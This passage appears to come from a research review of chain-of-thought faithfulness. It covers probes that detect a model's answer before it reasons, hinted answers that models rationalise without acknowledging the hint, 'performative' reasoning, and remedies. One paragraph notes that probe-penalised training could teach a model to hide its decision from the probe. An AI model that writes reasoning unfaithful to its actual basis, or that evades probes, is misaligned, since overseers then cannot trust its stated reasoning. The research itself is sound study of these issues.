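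This supports the claim about ordinary practice in a way that steering can't, since nobody added an answer to the activations. But it is a single case, and the user supplied the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied a similar situation in several model families by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. The models sometimes switched to the hinted option and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the hint. Probes could predict this motivated reasoning from the activations before the model wrote anything.

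Suggested answers don't always take effect so early, however. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested eight models on five sets of questions, mostly about common sense and analytical reasoning. After each step of the written reasoning, they asked the model for an answer and measured its confidence in the answer it would eventually give:

cᵢ = P(final answer | question, first i steps)

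If the answer is already fixed, c should start high and stay there. If the model works the answer out in the text, c should rise as the steps accumulate.

In some runs, the researchers added a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the answer. In two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, confidence in the hinted answer often rose during the reasoning, even when the reasoning never acknowledged the hint's influence. This unfaithful text still seemed to guide the model toward the answer. In the two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start, including when the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

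In a test without hints, Lewis-Lim and colleagues also compared each model's immediate answer with its answer after reasoning. The answers differed in 25% of cases for instruction-tuned models, 24% for reasoning models and 65% for models trained by imitation. The instruction-tuned group includes Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models that Cox and colleagues steered. On most tasks, the confidence of instruction-tuned models hardly changed during reasoning, but it changed more on graduate-level science questions.

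The 65% may be too high. An imitation-trained model has learned to reason at length, so its answer when told to stop immediately may not reflect what it has already worked out. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers lagged behind their probes in smaller models of this kind, and suggested that the unfamiliar prompt could be responsible. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a flat line is also ambiguous, because a model can consider the alternatives and return to its first choice, or accurately describe reasoning it has already done internally.

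Boppana and colleagues looked for what they call performative reasoning, in which the model is confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was given a multiple-choice question about the term "New World Order". From the beginning, a probe assigned over 90% probability to the model's eventual answer. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability stayed the same.

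To measure this more generally, they had a second language model read the reasoning so far and identify the answer it had reached, if any. They then compared how quickly the second model and the probe improved as the text grew longer, where a slope difference of 0 means that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a smaller contrast between easy and hard questions.

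Much of the text on easy questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% cut the number of tokens by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy. But this doesn't show that the early answer shaped the unnecessary text. The model might go through the options the same way whatever its early answer was, because training has taught it to write long reasoning.

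Signs of reconsideration offer some evidence on this. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 0.045 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per step on the recall questions, but only 0.020 when the probe was confident throughout. The model's confidence and its text are evidently connected, but the abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief implies more than a twofold difference.

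The models differed in whether the internal change or the written one came first. On recall questions, reconsiderations appeared in DeepSeek-R1's text about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, which suggests that the internal change came first. In GPT-OSS 120B, the text tended to change before the probe's prediction did. The results varied substantially with the number of steps the researchers counted, so they don't establish a general order for either model.

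In multi-step arithmetic, a model may have no answer before it starts writing. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* that models had not derived the answer when they finished reading the problem, and computed the intermediate results as they wrote. Models seem to have early answers most often on questions they can settle by recall, which is also where Cox and colleagues' probes worked best. Researchers have also looked for rationalisation in unedited answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), for example, reversed comparisons and checked for a consistent bias towards "yes" or "no".

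### Reducing the influence of an early answer

If an early answer does shape the reasoning in ordinary runs, asking the model to check its work might be a simple remedy. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested this on 40 questions per benchmark by adding "Wait, let me verify each step..." after the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 27.5% to 77.5% for Qwen 3.5 9B on logical deduction, but fell from 87.5% to 65.0% for Llama 3.1 8B on ProntoQA, where the model had already committed strongly to its answer. Llama's accuracy on the graduate-level science questions rose from 0% to 40%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so many of its original replies probably had no usable answer, and some of the gain may come from fixing those.

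Esakkiraja and colleagues propose changing the training instead. During reinforcement learning, they would penalise a model if a probe could predict its decision confidently before the reasoning began. They leave the details and the experiment to future work. One simple version would be

reward = task reward − λ × |2p − 1|

where p is the probe's probability of a tool call and λ sets the size of the penalty. With p = 0.9992, as in the request for a salon in Pleasanton, the penalty would be almost the full λ. With p = 0.5 it would be zero.

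The model could learn to encode its decision in a way the probe doesn't detect, while still making it early. Training a new probe afterwards would show whether the signal had only moved to another direction, but a linear probe could miss a more complicated encoding. The penalty would also apply to good early decisions, such as calling the search function for the salon. The model might learn to write hesitantly about such requests, which would make its reasoning more performative.

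Cox and colleagues also suggest, as future work, adapting their steering experiments to reduce post-hoc reasoning. A fixed push could not do this for every question, because a push toward "no" weakens an early "yes" but strengthens an early "no". Researchers would have to measure the signal first and then push against it by the right amount, or set it to the midpoint as described above. They could then repeat the test with misleading reasoning to see whether the model's answers depended more on the written reasoning.

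That would also make the model more vulnerable to its own mistakes. Cox and colleagues think a model that knows the answer to an easy question should perhaps keep it despite an error in its written reasoning, although the answer would then be unfaithful to that reasoning. When Kang and colleagues subtracted the doubt vector, GPT-OSS 20B more often followed the error they had inserted.
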